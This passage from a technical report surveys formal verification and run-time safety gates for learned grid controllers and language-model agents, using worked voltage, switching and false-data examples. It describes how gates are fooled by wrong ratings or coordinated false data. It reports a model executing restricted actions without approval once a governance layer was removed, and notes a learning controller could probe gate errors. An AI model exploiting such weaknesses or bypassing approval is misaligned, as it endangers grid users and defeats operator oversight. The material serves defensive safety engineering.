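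The new deviation never exceeds 0.03, which proves the limit of 0.05.

For larger networks, engineers hand the case-splitting to a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Take a neuron with input z between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output a must satisfy

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le u\,b, \quad a \le z - l(1-b), \quad b \in \{0,1\}$$

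Setting the binary variable b to 0 forces the neuron's output to zero, and setting it to 1 forces the output to equal the input. The solver then searches for the input that causes the largest violation. If it finishes, it returns the exact size of that violation and the input that causes it. If it stops early, it can still give a valid upper bound, though the bound may be loose. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so solving time can grow exponentially, although solvers usually discard most cases in large groups.

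Bound propagation is a compromise between the two. It encloses each neuron between straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

In the example, setting α to 1 for the first neuron makes its output at least d − 0.02, and the upper line makes the second neuron's output at most d/3. The new deviation is therefore at most 0.02 + d/6, which is 0.03 when d is 0.06. In this case the bound is exact, even without splitting. With α at 0, the bound is 0.07, no better than intervals give, so verification software adjusts α to tighten it. One pass is fast, but in a deep network the slack builds up from layer to layer. When the bound is too loose, the software can split the doubtful neurons into cases and recompute it. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", which an assessor should treat as a failure to prove safety.

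All these calculations take X to be 0.5. If the real value is 0.1, a deviation of 0.06 falls only to 0.054, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. The proof then no longer describes the grid, even though its algebra is correct. Switching or an error in the utility's network records could cause this mismatch. Proving the limit for a range of X is safer. At the highest starting voltage, the new deviation is 0.06(1 − X), so the limit holds only if X is at least about 0.17. A utility could check that figure against measurements.

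### Results for learned power flow

Research on such guarantees for power grids began with neural networks that calculate optimal power flow, the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand within the grid's limits. These neural networks imitate a slower conventional solver and do not operate switches, but the same mathematics would apply to a controller.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) used mixed-integer programs to find the worst violations of grid limits that a neural network could cause on grids of up to 300 buses. On a 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, while the mixed-integer program found a worst case of 510.8 MW, nearly 33 times as large. On a 57-bus grid, the method proved that no combination of loads within the range considered would overload a line. The calculation took about five minutes on average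 on a laptop. Finding how far the neural network's answer could be from the best one was harder, and on the two largest grids that calculation was unfinished after three hours.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of loads used in training. When Venzke and colleagues trimmed the range by eight percentage points at each end and rechecked the same networks, the worst cases shrank by more than 80% on the three grids they examined. A developer can therefore get a stronger guarantee by training a controller on a wider range of conditions than it will be allowed to operate in.

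To save time, the program treated a neuron as permanently on or off if it had never changed in the samples, which was true of more than half of the neurons. An untested input could still switch one of them, so the guarantee rests partly on sampling. An assessor should ask for separate proof of any assumption like this.

The calculation also used a simplified model, direct-current (DC) power flow, which treats the size of every voltage as constant. It therefore cannot prove anything about voltage limits, and voltage collapse was central to the Wyoming disturbance. The full alternating-current (AC) equations are much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites researchers who could not establish the exact worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

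Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, got much further by using bound propagation. Their main design predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates the line flows and generator outputs from it. During training, they penalised the network for its worst possible violation as well as its errors on examples. They then searched for a guaranteed upper bound on each kind of violation, with a time limit of 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. The table shows how far a voltage could go beyond its permitted range, as a percentage of normal voltage.

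| Grid | Proved ceiling, ordinary training | Proved ceiling, trained with the penalty | Worst in 5,000 tests, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 344% | 13% | 0% |
| 118 buses | 132% | 38% | 2% |
| 300 buses | 273% | 37% | 8% |
| 793 buses | 5,300% | 35% | 5% |

For the penalised networks, the true worst case lies somewhere between the last two columns. The 5,300% ceiling has no physical meaning and only shows how loose the bounds can become. Training with the penalty made the bounds far tighter, but grids normally keep voltage within about 5 to 10% of its nominal value, so a possible excess of 35% falls far short of demonstrating safety. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating limits as verified, meaning that they calculated a ceiling for every violation, but most of those ceilings are above zero. They did prove that the 57-bus network never exceeds a line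 limit.

Even that result applies only to the voltages the network predicts, which may differ from the grid's actual voltages. On the 793-bus grid, the loads implied by the predicted voltages differed from the actual loads by about 15% at individual buses. The difference was 10.5% with ordinary training, so the training that tightened the guarantee also made the predictions less accurate.

### Stability over many steps

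These results cover a single decision, but a voltage controller measures and corrects continually. Suppose the plant in the example would hold the deviation at 0.06 without correction, and the controller resets q after each measurement. With X at 0.5, the deviation goes from 0.06 to 0.03, then to 0.05, 0.035 and 0.045, before eventually settling at 0.04. With X at 1.5, as on a long, weak line, it alternates between 0.06 and −0.03 forever. A one-step check would miss this oscillation, because a single correction brings any starting deviation in the range to between −0.03 and 0.02, which is within a limit of ±0.05.

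The usual way to prove that a system settles is to find a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of stored energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) < 0 \quad \text{whenever } x_k \ne 0$$

Here x is the distance from the resting state. Engineers often try V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix they have to find. If the condition holds everywhere, the system returns to rest from any starting point, but it may exceed its limits on the way back.

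Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, apply this to solar inverters that control voltage. Each inverter moves part of the way towards the setting that its network φ recommends:

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \varepsilon\left(\varphi(v_k) - q_k\right), \qquad \varepsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1+L^2\lVert X\rVert^2}\right\}$$

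In this formula, ε is the step size, L is the steepest slope of φ, and ‖X‖ measures how strongly all the inverters together affect the voltages. For the two-neuron controller, L is 2, so the step must be below 1 at X = 0.5 and below 0.2 at X = 1.5. With a step of 0.1, the earlier case that oscillated forever now settles at a deviation of 0.03.

The proof also requires φ to be monotone, which here means that higher voltages lead to less reactive power. Earlier designs imposed this on each inverter separately. Yuan and colleagues need it only for the inverters taken together:

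$$\sum_i \left(\varphi_i(v) - \varphi_i(v')\right)\left(v_i - v_i'\right) \le 0 \quad \text{for any two sets of voltages } v \text{ and } v'$$

One inverter may then break the rule if others compensate, which lets inverters make better use of shared measurements. The structure of the networks guarantees the condition whatever weights training produces, so nobody has to search for violations afterwards. Only the step limit still has to be calculated, which is easy to do in advance.

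The test system was a 49-bus model of a university campus in San Diego, with 13 controlled solar plants. The stability proof holds from any starting point on a simplified linear model. On the actual power-flow equations, it guarantees only that the system settles if it starts close enough to the resting state, and Yuan and colleagues don't establish how close. The analysis also assumes that ordinary power flows stay constant while the controllers settle, and it omits a step that caps settings at an inverter's capacity. A utility would have to show that these gaps don't matter on its own feeders.

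Frequency controllers use similar methods. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) notes that several learned designs rely on monotone networks. Requiring monotonicity makes the proof easier but excludes any controller that would do better by sometimes responding in the other direction.

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to imitate an optimiser that makes wind turbines release energy from their spinning rotors when frequency falls. During training, a solver looks for a matrix P that satisfies the Lyapunov condition for the network and a four-variable model of the grid. The condition is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve. The software must check a matrix with 2(4 + m)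 rows for a network with m neurons, or 208 rows for 100 neurons. This is manageable for a small controller, but the computation required rises steeply with size.

A simpler learned controller in the same study shows why stability needs its own proof. Without a stability condition, it kept the first dip in frequency within the limit but then became unstable. The frequency settled when Kamal and colleagues added the condition.

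They also simulated their neural controller on a detailed 33-node microgrid. After a sudden imbalance of 0.75 MW, frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and to about 59.5 hertz, the chosen limit, with it. However, the proof does not cover the frequency limit, and in some runs on the simpler model the frequency went slightly past it. The stability condition also does not cover a rule they added that sets small control signals to zero. "Performance-guaranteed" in the title therefore overstates what they proved.

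### Staying within limits over time

Barrier functions address the question that stability leaves open, whether the system ever crosses a limit. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, then proves that

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

for every safe state. A system that starts safe then stays safe indefinitely. For a frequency limit of 59.5 hertz, h could be the frequency minus 59.5. With γ at 0.1, a margin of 0.20 hertz may shrink to no less than 0.18 in the next step, so the controller has to slow the fall before it reaches the limit.

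A suitable h is hard to find. The simple margin above often fails, because a grid's frequency may be within its limit but already falling too fast for the batteries to stop it. Those states must count as unsafe too. For a neural controller, someone must then prove the inequality over the whole safe region. This is the same kind of problem that case-splitting and bound propagation solve, and it takes just as much computation. Kamal and colleagues cite earlier work that builds barrier functions into reinforcement learning for frequency control. The same inequality can also be used to filter individual actions during operation.

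Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could get to. Starting from a set R₀, it repeatedly applies

$$R_{k+1} = \{F(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W\}$$

where W contains the possible disturbances, such as changes in load. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. Software usually computes a slightly larger set at each step because the exact one is too complicated to store.

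The excess can grow quickly. In the voltage example with X at 0.5, suppose the uncorrected deviation is a fixed value somewhere from 0 to 0.06. After one correction, the deviation lies between 0 and 0.03. A program that keeps only this range does not record which uncorrected value led to which result, so it gives 0.06 as the highest deviation after the second correction. The true figure is 0.05, so the program would fail to prove a limit that the system stays within.

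More precise methods can store results for regularly spaced points covering all possible states. With 100 points for each variable, four variables need 100 million points and ten need 10²⁰, which is too many to calculate. Reachability analysis is therefore practical for a small model of one plant or microgrid, but a detailed model of a whole feeder would need coarser sets. Giraud and colleagues' method checks one moment at a time. It does not yet cover limits that link successive moments, such as how fast a generator can change its output, which they leave to future work.

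### What resists proof

Most of the results above concern quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltage or generator output. Restoration depends on switches, which are either open or closed. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) come closest to this problem. They trained neural networks to choose which lines to turn off when there is a risk of wildfire, a decision that took a conventional solver more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. They then searched for the conditions in which a network's choices would force the utility to cut the most load, even if operators adjusted the generators as well as possible.

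The search took between 1 and 31 seconds on grids of 14 to 118 buses and neural networks with up to 9.6 million parameters. It always found a worse case than 100 random trials did. With the largest neural network on the 24-bus grid, the loss of load it found was 2.6 times as large as in the worst random trial. But the search proves only that the worst case is at least this bad. That can justify rejecting a controller, but approving one would require proof that the loss can't exceed some limit, which Chevalier and colleagues plan to work on next.

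The switches caused part of the difficulty. To make the search possible, the program let lines be partly on, then rounded each one to on or off. In one case on the 118-bus grid, rounding increased the amount of load cut 2.7-fold, so a proof about the unrounded version would have missed most of the cut.

Every switching action also changes the grid that the proof describes. In the earlier restoration example, closing the tie raised the impedance to the end of the line from 6 to 10 ohms. If X rose from 0.5 in the same proportion, the largest step that Yuan and colleagues' formula allows for the two-neuron controller would fall from 1 to about 0.53. A controller that can operate up to four of 20 switches can create 6,195 new arrangements. At 100 seconds each, proving one property for all of them would take one machine about a week. The utility would have to repeat this work after every retraining,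 which is feasible for a single feeder but hard for 500.

Another approach is to add a learned part to a conventional controller that stays stable when equipment joins or leaves the network, in order to improve its performance. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) tests this on a model of a small direct-current grid, where the learned part improved the voltage response to disturbances.

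The alternating-current equations are hard to bound because power is the product of voltage and current, and bounding methods have to enclose this curved relationship between flat surfaces. Small errors can also become very large. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with very low impedance, where a 1% error in a predicted voltage becomes a current error of about 50 times the base value used for the calculation.

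Controllers that are stable separately may be unstable together. Suppose three copies of the two-neuron controller share one connection point, each with X at 0.5. Any one alone would settle at a deviation of 0.04. Together they triple the response, as a single controller with X at 1.5 would, and the voltage deviation swings between 0.06 and −0.03 indefinitely. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by including all 13 plants in the same proof. If a customer then installs a fourteenth with different software, the proof no longer applies. In Kamal and colleagues' study, the evidence for the case with two learned controllers comes only from simulation.

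Language-model agents are the hardest case. A voltage controller has a few numerical inputs with known ranges, while an agent reads text. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, and no natural way to group them into ranges. Leading models are also far larger than any network in these studies, their output can vary between runs, and an agent's behaviour depends on the tools it calls. The property to prove is also difficult to write down, because an instruction such as "restore supply safely" has no mathematical definition. Al-Refai and colleagues identify limited use of formal verification as a gap for AI agents in all four fields they survey.

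### Verifying a small component instead

A gate like the one described earlier avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody needs to prove anything about a learned controller if a simpler component controls which commands reach the grid. *Assured autonomy* notes that instructions in a language model's prompt cannot serve as this gate, because nothing forces the model to obey them.

For the voltage controller, the component could be one line of code that replaces any setting above the following value with the value itself:

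$$q \le -\frac{d-0.05}{X}$$

Substituting this into d + Xq gives at most 0.05, whatever the controller recommends. The proof takes one step and would hold whether the controller was a network of two neurons, a network of ten million or a language model. It also remains valid after retraining, which would invalidate a proof about the network itself. A similar lower limit on q would prevent the voltage from falling too far.

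For switching, the gate can be a short list of conditions. If it has ten yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a section has a tag or a fallen-line report, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations in well under a second. An engineer could use this check to prove that the gate never lets a switch close when a tag is active. Numerical conditions, such as the 600 A limit on feeder B, need some algebra but no search through a neural network.

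This approach still depends on the model of the grid. Suppose the utility knows only that X lies between 0.1 and 1.5, and the deviation is 0.06. If X is 0.1, the plant must absorb at least 0.1 units of reactive power to bring the deviation down to 0.05. If X is 1.5, absorbing more than about 0.073 units takes the deviation below −0.05. No setting is safe in both cases, so no gate can guarantee a safe setting, however simple or well verified the gate is. The utility would have to measure X more accurately or give the plant another way to reduce the voltage, such as cutting its output.

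Verifying the gate also doesn't show that the controller is useful. If the gate blocks every proposal, no power is restored, so the proof must also cover the fallback and the state in which it leaves the grid. For FLISR, the fallback can be the programmed logic that utilities already use, which is much easier to analyse than a neural network. Testing can then assess how well the learned controller restores supply, since an occasional poor result would mean minutes of lost supply rather than a death.

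## Checking each action before it is carried out

Run-time assurance means checking a controller's commands while it operates. An unverified controller, such as a neural network or a language-model agent, proposes an action. A simpler program that engineers have verified then approves, changes or blocks the action.

Military aircraft already use this method. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

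Blocking a bad command is easier than choosing what to do instead. An aircraft heading for the ground has an obvious recovery manoeuvre, but a grid often has none, because disconnecting equipment, reversing the last action and doing nothing can each be the wrong response. The designs below differ mainly in what they do in place of a blocked command.

### Four ways to intervene

| Design | Response to an unsafe proposal | Best suited to | Main weakness |
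|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Hands control to a trusted controller | Fast, continuous control, such as an inverter's voltage | The trusted controller must still be able to recover |
| Shield | Removes or vetoes the unsafe choice | Switching, where the choices form a list | It may leave no useful choice |
| Nearest-action filter | Changes the proposal as little as possible | Generator output and reactive power | "Nearest" means little for switches |
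| Gate | Tests the proposal on a network model, then releases or blocks it | Single commands from any source | It repeats the model's errors |

The Simplex rule fits in one formula, which *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives in essentially this form:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state lies in } S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

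Here u_des is the action the learned controller proposes, u_b is the trusted controller's action, and S is the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the system within limits. As with barrier functions, a state can be within limits and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested this kind of check on a microgrid in a real-time simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, with a conventional controller as backup. They used a barrier function to prove the backup safe and to derive the rule for switching to it. To test the rule, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup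 took over on average about three control steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed its limit. Switching this late takes little control away from the neural network, but a small delay in the check could use up the whole margin.

A shield can remove, or "mask", unsafe choices before the controller picks one. The storm-restoration program by Amani and colleagues works this way. *Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration* (2025) masks actions that would create a loop in the network. Software can find loops from the switch positions alone, but finding overloads takes a power-flow calculation for each option. At 20 milliseconds per calculation, checking the 6,195 arrangements in the earlier example would take about two minutes. Letting the controller choose first and checking only that choice is quicker.

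A nearest-action filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to } u \text{ being safe}$$

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If a solar plant must absorb at least 0.02 units of reactive power and the controller proposes 0.01, the filter changes the command to 0.02. The ideal filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) leaves every safe action unchanged. Finding the nearest safe action can take too long when there are many controls. *FAITH* (2026) speeds up the search by training a second neural network to approximate the answer, but an assessor must then verify that network too. For switches, the nearest alternative may be a different tie switch that feeds a damaged section, so blocking the command is usually better than altering it.

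### One transfer through a gate

Suppose the controller requests closing the tie switch so that feeder B supplies the last section of feeder A. The gate handles the request in six steps.

| Step | Question | Answer for this transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Is this a permitted type of command, for a switch that exists and is open? | Yes |
| Confirm authority | Does the envelope allow it, with no tag, fallen-line report or fire restriction, and no other switching on the same equipment? | Yes, if both switches around the fault are confirmed open |
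| Simulate | What will the currents and voltages be? | 550 A on feeder B, or 590 A if returning customers draw 20% more |
| Test limits | Do loading, voltage and protection all pass? | Loading passes at 590 A against 600 A; voltage and protection need their own calculations |
| Test contingencies | What happens if something else fails next? | It depends on feeder B's own generation |
| Release or escalate | Do all the tests pass? | If so, send one command and measure the result; if not, call the operator |

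A check of the protection settings could rule out this transfer, because in the earlier calculation a fault at the new far end drew only 720 A, below the 800 A at which feeder B's relay trips. One remedy is a recloser at the tie that trips at 400 A, well above the 240 A the last section might draw and well below the 720 A fault current.

The contingency test covers the next failure. *Assured autonomy* describes a planning study called N-1-1, which applies one loss, allows corrective action and then applies a second loss. A self-healing action is the corrective action between the two losses, so the gate should simulate the second loss before releasing the action. For example, a solar plant on feeder B might supply 60 A of its customers' demand. If the plant trips after the transfer, the current from the substation rises to about 610 A, or 650 A with the allowance for returning customers. A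 gate that tested only the present state would miss this increase.

All these results depend on the recorded rating. If the 600 A figure is 20% too high, the real limit is 500 A. The approved transfer then overloads feeder B by 10%, or by 18% if returning customers draw the extra power. Neither repeating the check nor adding a second gate that reads the same record would reveal the error.

### Three systems tested in 2026

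In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate for language-model agents and measured the effect of this kind of error. The agent has no direct access to the equipment and can only submit a command of a fixed type, which the gate tests on a model of the grid. The gate checks that the network stays connected, that lines and generators stay within limits, and that the command does not cut too much load. If any check fails, the gate sends no command, lists the violated limits and escalates.

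The test grid was a 14-bus simulation with line ratings that Rafy made up for the experiment. A random program stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 simulated attacks. The gate released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. But Rafy points out that this result shows only that the software follows its own rules, because the gate and the scoring used the same model and ratings.

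Rafy then introduced errors into the gate's data. When real line ratings were 5% below the recorded ones, the gate accepted 10% of unsafe actions, and when they were 20% below, it accepted 30%. When the measured loads were wrong by up to 20%, it accepted only 5.6%, partly because high and low errors cancelled out.

The gate can check commands to open a line, change a generator's output or cut load, but not commands to close a switch. Closing a switch is the most important command for FLISR because it restores power and can energise a fallen line.

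Shamseldein's generator controller checks each action in two stages. The controller is a Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns to continue recorded sequences of grid states and actions, much as a language model continues text. The first stage takes about 2 milliseconds to estimate line flows and check voltages. The second stage treats all 48 generators as one large machine and simulates the next second. It rejects the action if frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz or change faster than 0.5 hertz per second. After a rejection, ordinary automatic generation control takes over.

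On a simulated 140-bus grid, the check rejected about 1% of proposals from one trained version of the AI, running on the kind of grid it had been trained on. With another version, it rejected 95 to 100%. When Shamseldein restored the heavy generators that wind power had replaced in the test grid, it rejected 99.9%. Falling back on the conventional controller kept frequency steady, but that controller was then choosing nearly every action. A rising rejection rate is therefore a useful warning that the grid no longer resembles the training data.

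The controller's 99% reduction in control error is also less impressive than it sounds. As Shamseldein acknowledges, the conventional controller's error was already close to zero, and the simulator forced supply and demand to balance at every step.

Shamseldein also simulated the loss of 20 lines, one at a time, and the power-flow software found no solution in 19 cases. Shamseldein attributes this to the solver and the test model, but a missing solution can also be a sign of voltage collapse. A gate cannot determine the cause in time, so it should block the action whenever the software finds no solution.

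*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an action is permitted, not how it would physically affect the grid. Its language model answers operators' questions using a model of the Greek transmission network. A separate layer enforces four rules: only listed tools may run, each request has a limited number of steps, certain tools need an operator's approval, and every number the layer certifies must come from a calculation or a validated input. An approval works once, for one tool with fixed settings, and expires after five minutes by default. An approval to close a tie switch should expire much sooner, because the feeder's load can change within minutes.

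The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four small open-weight models, including runs with malicious instructions. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, one of those models carried out the restricted action without approval in all 45 runs that called for that action. This is good evidence that the layer, not the model, provided the protection. Only 180 of the 1,416 runs tested the approval rule, so by the earlier formula its failure rate could be as high as 1.7%. Reviewing the code would provide stronger evidence than more runs.

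The restricted tools simulate a line outage and run two kinds of forecast, and none of them operates a switch. An approval rule also cannot ensure that a request is right. In three runs of a related test, the model generated a request to simulate the loss of one line when the operator had specified two, and the layer correctly held that mistaken request for approval.

All three studies are simulations or trials on a network model, and none controlled live equipment. The table shows what each system checks before it releases an action.

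| Check | Rafy | Shamseldein | Mylonas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line overloads | Yes, simplified | Yes, simplified | No |
| Voltage limits | No | Yes, but not voltage collapse | No |
| Frequency | No | Yes, with all generators as one | No |
| Oscillations between regions | No | No | No |
| Loss of another element afterwards | No | No | No |
| Whether protection still works | No | No | No |
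| Operator's approval | Only after a block | No | Yes, for three tools |

A utility could combine one system's authority checks with another's physical checks, but the combination would still miss several of the hazards that have caused blackouts.

### Safe steps, unsafe sequence

A gate that tests one command at a time can approve a series of commands that together cause harm. One example is repeated reclosing near data centres that count voltage dips, as in Virginia. A power-flow model doesn't count the dips, so each attempt would look as harmless as the one before. The gate needs to keep a record of recent switching and limit repeated attempts.

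An approved action can also cause harm later, without any further command. If the gate approves the transfer at 4 p.m. with feeder B at 550 A, and demand rises 12% by 6 p.m., the feeder will then carry 616 A. Reopening the tie would cut off the customers it had restored. The gate should therefore test the transfer against the highest load forecast for the period until the repair is due to finish.

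Simulating the whole plan helps with both problems, provided the model includes these effects. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) have language-model agents write several restoration plans, each with a few steps. Software simulates each plan on a model of the grid, using the full alternating-current equations. The system carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, then plans again from the new state. So far they have tested it only in simulation, on networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses.

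Replanning keeps the plan up to date, but it can invalidate the safety check. A first step may be acceptable only because the second will relieve a feeder. If the new plan drops the second step, the grid stays in a state that was meant to be temporary. The gate should approve a step only if the grid could safely remain in the resulting state until an operator responds.

When several controllers act at once, each with its own gate, the gates can approve actions that are unsafe together. Suppose feeders A and C both lose power, and each has a controller that wants to move 200 A to feeder B. Both gates read 350 A on feeder B, calculate a new load of 550 A and approve the transfer. Feeder B ends up with 750 A, a load neither gate checked. A single gate for feeder B could prevent this by reserving capacity for each approved transfer until measurements confirm the result. This is harder where a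 customer's own software or a neighbouring utility controls some of the equipment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) lists coordination between controllers as an open problem for this kind of shield.

### When the check is too slow

Rafy's gate completed 95% of its checks in less than half a millisecond each, but this was on a 14-bus grid with simplified equations. Contingency tests take longer because the gate must repeat the power-flow calculation for each possible equipment loss. If each calculation takes 20 milliseconds and there are 5,000 possible losses, one processor would take 100 seconds. A hundred processors could finish in about one second, which is fast enough for FLISR but not for a controller that acts ten times a second.

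Shamseldein's second stage gives up some accuracy for speed, as such checks usually do. It models all 48 generators as one because simulating them separately would take too long. A single modelled generator cannot show oscillations between regions, in which groups of generators swing against each other. This omission matters because such oscillations occurred before the Iberian blackout.

Communication can take longer than the calculation. In Damare and colleagues' test, the neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator, and each exchange took 4.3 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control step. The switching rule ran inside the simulator, so it could still act in time. If the rule had also run on the outside computer, the delay would have used nearly half of its 9-millisecond margin.

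For fast control, engineers can do most of the analysis in advance. Before operation, Damare and colleagues computed their barrier function, a polynomial with between 41 and 92 terms, and derived the switching rule from it, so the software only had to evaluate the rule at each control step. Remedial action schemes similarly store a studied response for each condition. Both methods need new studies when the grid changes, and neither covers a situation that nobody studied. If an action must be taken too quickly to check and is too unusual to study in advance, the learned controller should not have authority to take it.

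### When blocking does the harm

Safety margins make a gate block some safe commands as well as dangerous ones. If the utility lowers feeder B's limit from 600 A to 500 A in case the rating is wrong, the gate blocks the transfer. If the rating was right, everyone on the last section waits for power even though the transfer would have been safe.

Xia measured how often safe requests were blocked by a gate that decides whether solar plants may release curtailed power. A stricter version, designed to resist false data, rejected 22% of safe requests. All of these were within 1% of the voltage limit, and Xia had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary service would probably be much lower. For solar power, a wrongful block loses only some energy and income. If a FLISR gate wrongly blocked 22% of 200 sequences a year, 44 would wait for an operator. If each wait affected 500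 customers for five minutes, it would add up to 110,000 customer minutes of interruption a year. In a storm, when an operator might take an hour to respond, the figure could be twelve times as high.

Blocking is more dangerous when the grid is already in trouble. Malik's shield simulates one step ahead, vetoes any action that would load a line above 98% of its rating, and does nothing instead. Malik tested it on a small simulated grid after the loss of a line. With the shield, an ordinary learned controller lasted 158 of 200 steps, compared with 50 without it. But the highest line loading still averaged 114%, and the shield vetoed about 24 actions per run. Doing nothing cannot relieve an overload that already exists. The same type of shield worked much better with a controller that had a more limited set of strategies. That version lasted all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 85% and hardly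 any vetoes. (The paper still contains an instruction to insert its charts, so the exact figures call for some caution.)

These results support a warning from Hobbs and colleagues that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the controller itself. They also expose a flaw in the veto rule. Suppose a line is at 120% of its rating and the controller proposes an action that would bring it down to 105%. A rule that vetoes any action leaving a line above 98% would block this improvement, and the line would stay at 120%. Rafy's gate has the same flaw, since it releases only actions that leave every limit satisfied.

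A better rule compares the action with doing nothing. If V(a) is the worst overload after action a, and V(0) is the worst overload with no action, the gate can approve when

$$V(a) = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad V(a) < V(0)$$

provided that the action creates no new violation elsewhere. The blocks that protect people should stay absolute, because a smaller overload does not justify energising a line where a crew is working.

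After a block, the controller may be able to propose something smaller, such as restoring half a section. Each new attempt also gives an unsafe action another chance to pass. If the gate wrongly accepts 30% of unsafe actions, as Rafy's did with the worst ratings, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three unsafe proposals gets through is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

A controller that learns from each rejection could do worse than this, because it may learn to find the cases where the model is wrong. The envelope should therefore allow only one or two attempts per fault before programmed FLISR or an operator takes over.

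## Guarding against false data and wrong records

A controller and its gate usually rely on the same state estimate and utility records. If those inputs are wrong, the controller can propose a harmful action and the gate can approve it, even when both work as designed. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. For example, overstated line ratings let unsafe actions through Rafy's gate. In such cases, agreement between the controller and the gate is not evidence that the action is safe.

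### A solar plant on the wrong phase

Most feeders carry power on three conductors, called phases, and a small solar plant often connects to only one. Suppose a plant is on phase B, but the utility's records put it on phase A. The voltage is 103.0% of normal on phase A and 103.5% on phase B, and the limit is 105%. The utility has been holding the plant's output to 20 kilowatts (kW). The controller now requests the release of another 80 kW, which would raise the voltage on the plant's phase by 1.8 percentage points.

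The controller predicts a voltage of 104.8% on phase A. The gate repeats the calculation with the same records, gets the same result and approves. The voltage on phase B then rises to 105.3%.

Utilities do test their measurements for errors. The software compares each measurement z with the value ẑ that the state estimate implies, divides the difference by the measurement's typical error σ, and adds up the squares:

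$$J = \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \hat z_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

A high J sets off an alarm. A second test looks for any single measurement that is far from its estimated value.

Neither test would catch the wrong phase. Suppose customers draw 300 kW on each phase. The plant supplies 20 kW of the demand on phase B, so sensors at the substation measure 300 kW on A and 280 kW on B. Software that places the plant on phase A will infer a demand of 320 kW on A and 280 kW on B. Few customers' meters report in real time, so the only check on these figures is a forecast of 300 kW for each phase, with a typical error of 90 kW. Both figures are 20 kW away from the forecast, which gives

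$$J \approx 2 \times \left(\frac{20}{90}\right)^2 \approx 0.1$$

With so few measurements, the alarm threshold would be about 9.2, and the plant would have to produce more than 190 kW to reach it. The test detects disagreement, but the wrong record and a small forecasting error together fit the measurements well. Curtailment makes the wrong record even harder to detect, because the plant produces least just before the controller requests the release of its power.

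Attackers can also falsify measurements so that they agree with one another. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews research showing that such coordinated false data can pass these tests, so engineers have known of the weakness for more than a decade. Distribution networks are especially vulnerable because they have few other sensors to check a reading against.

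### Rechecking the claim with separate meters

In November 2026 Xia measured how gates perform when their data are wrong, using a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar plants. One simulation served as the real grid, and a second, built from records and measurements, served as the utility's model. Each of the 1,654 requests was to release curtailed power from two to five plants. Xia chose the amounts so that the true voltage would end just above or just below the 105% limit.

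With unfalsified data, an ordinary gate with bad-data tests approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When Xia falsified the readings that reached the utility through the solar plants' cloud service, the same gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. The test statistic, J, typically rose by 0.9, but it would have had to rise by about 30 to trigger an alarm.

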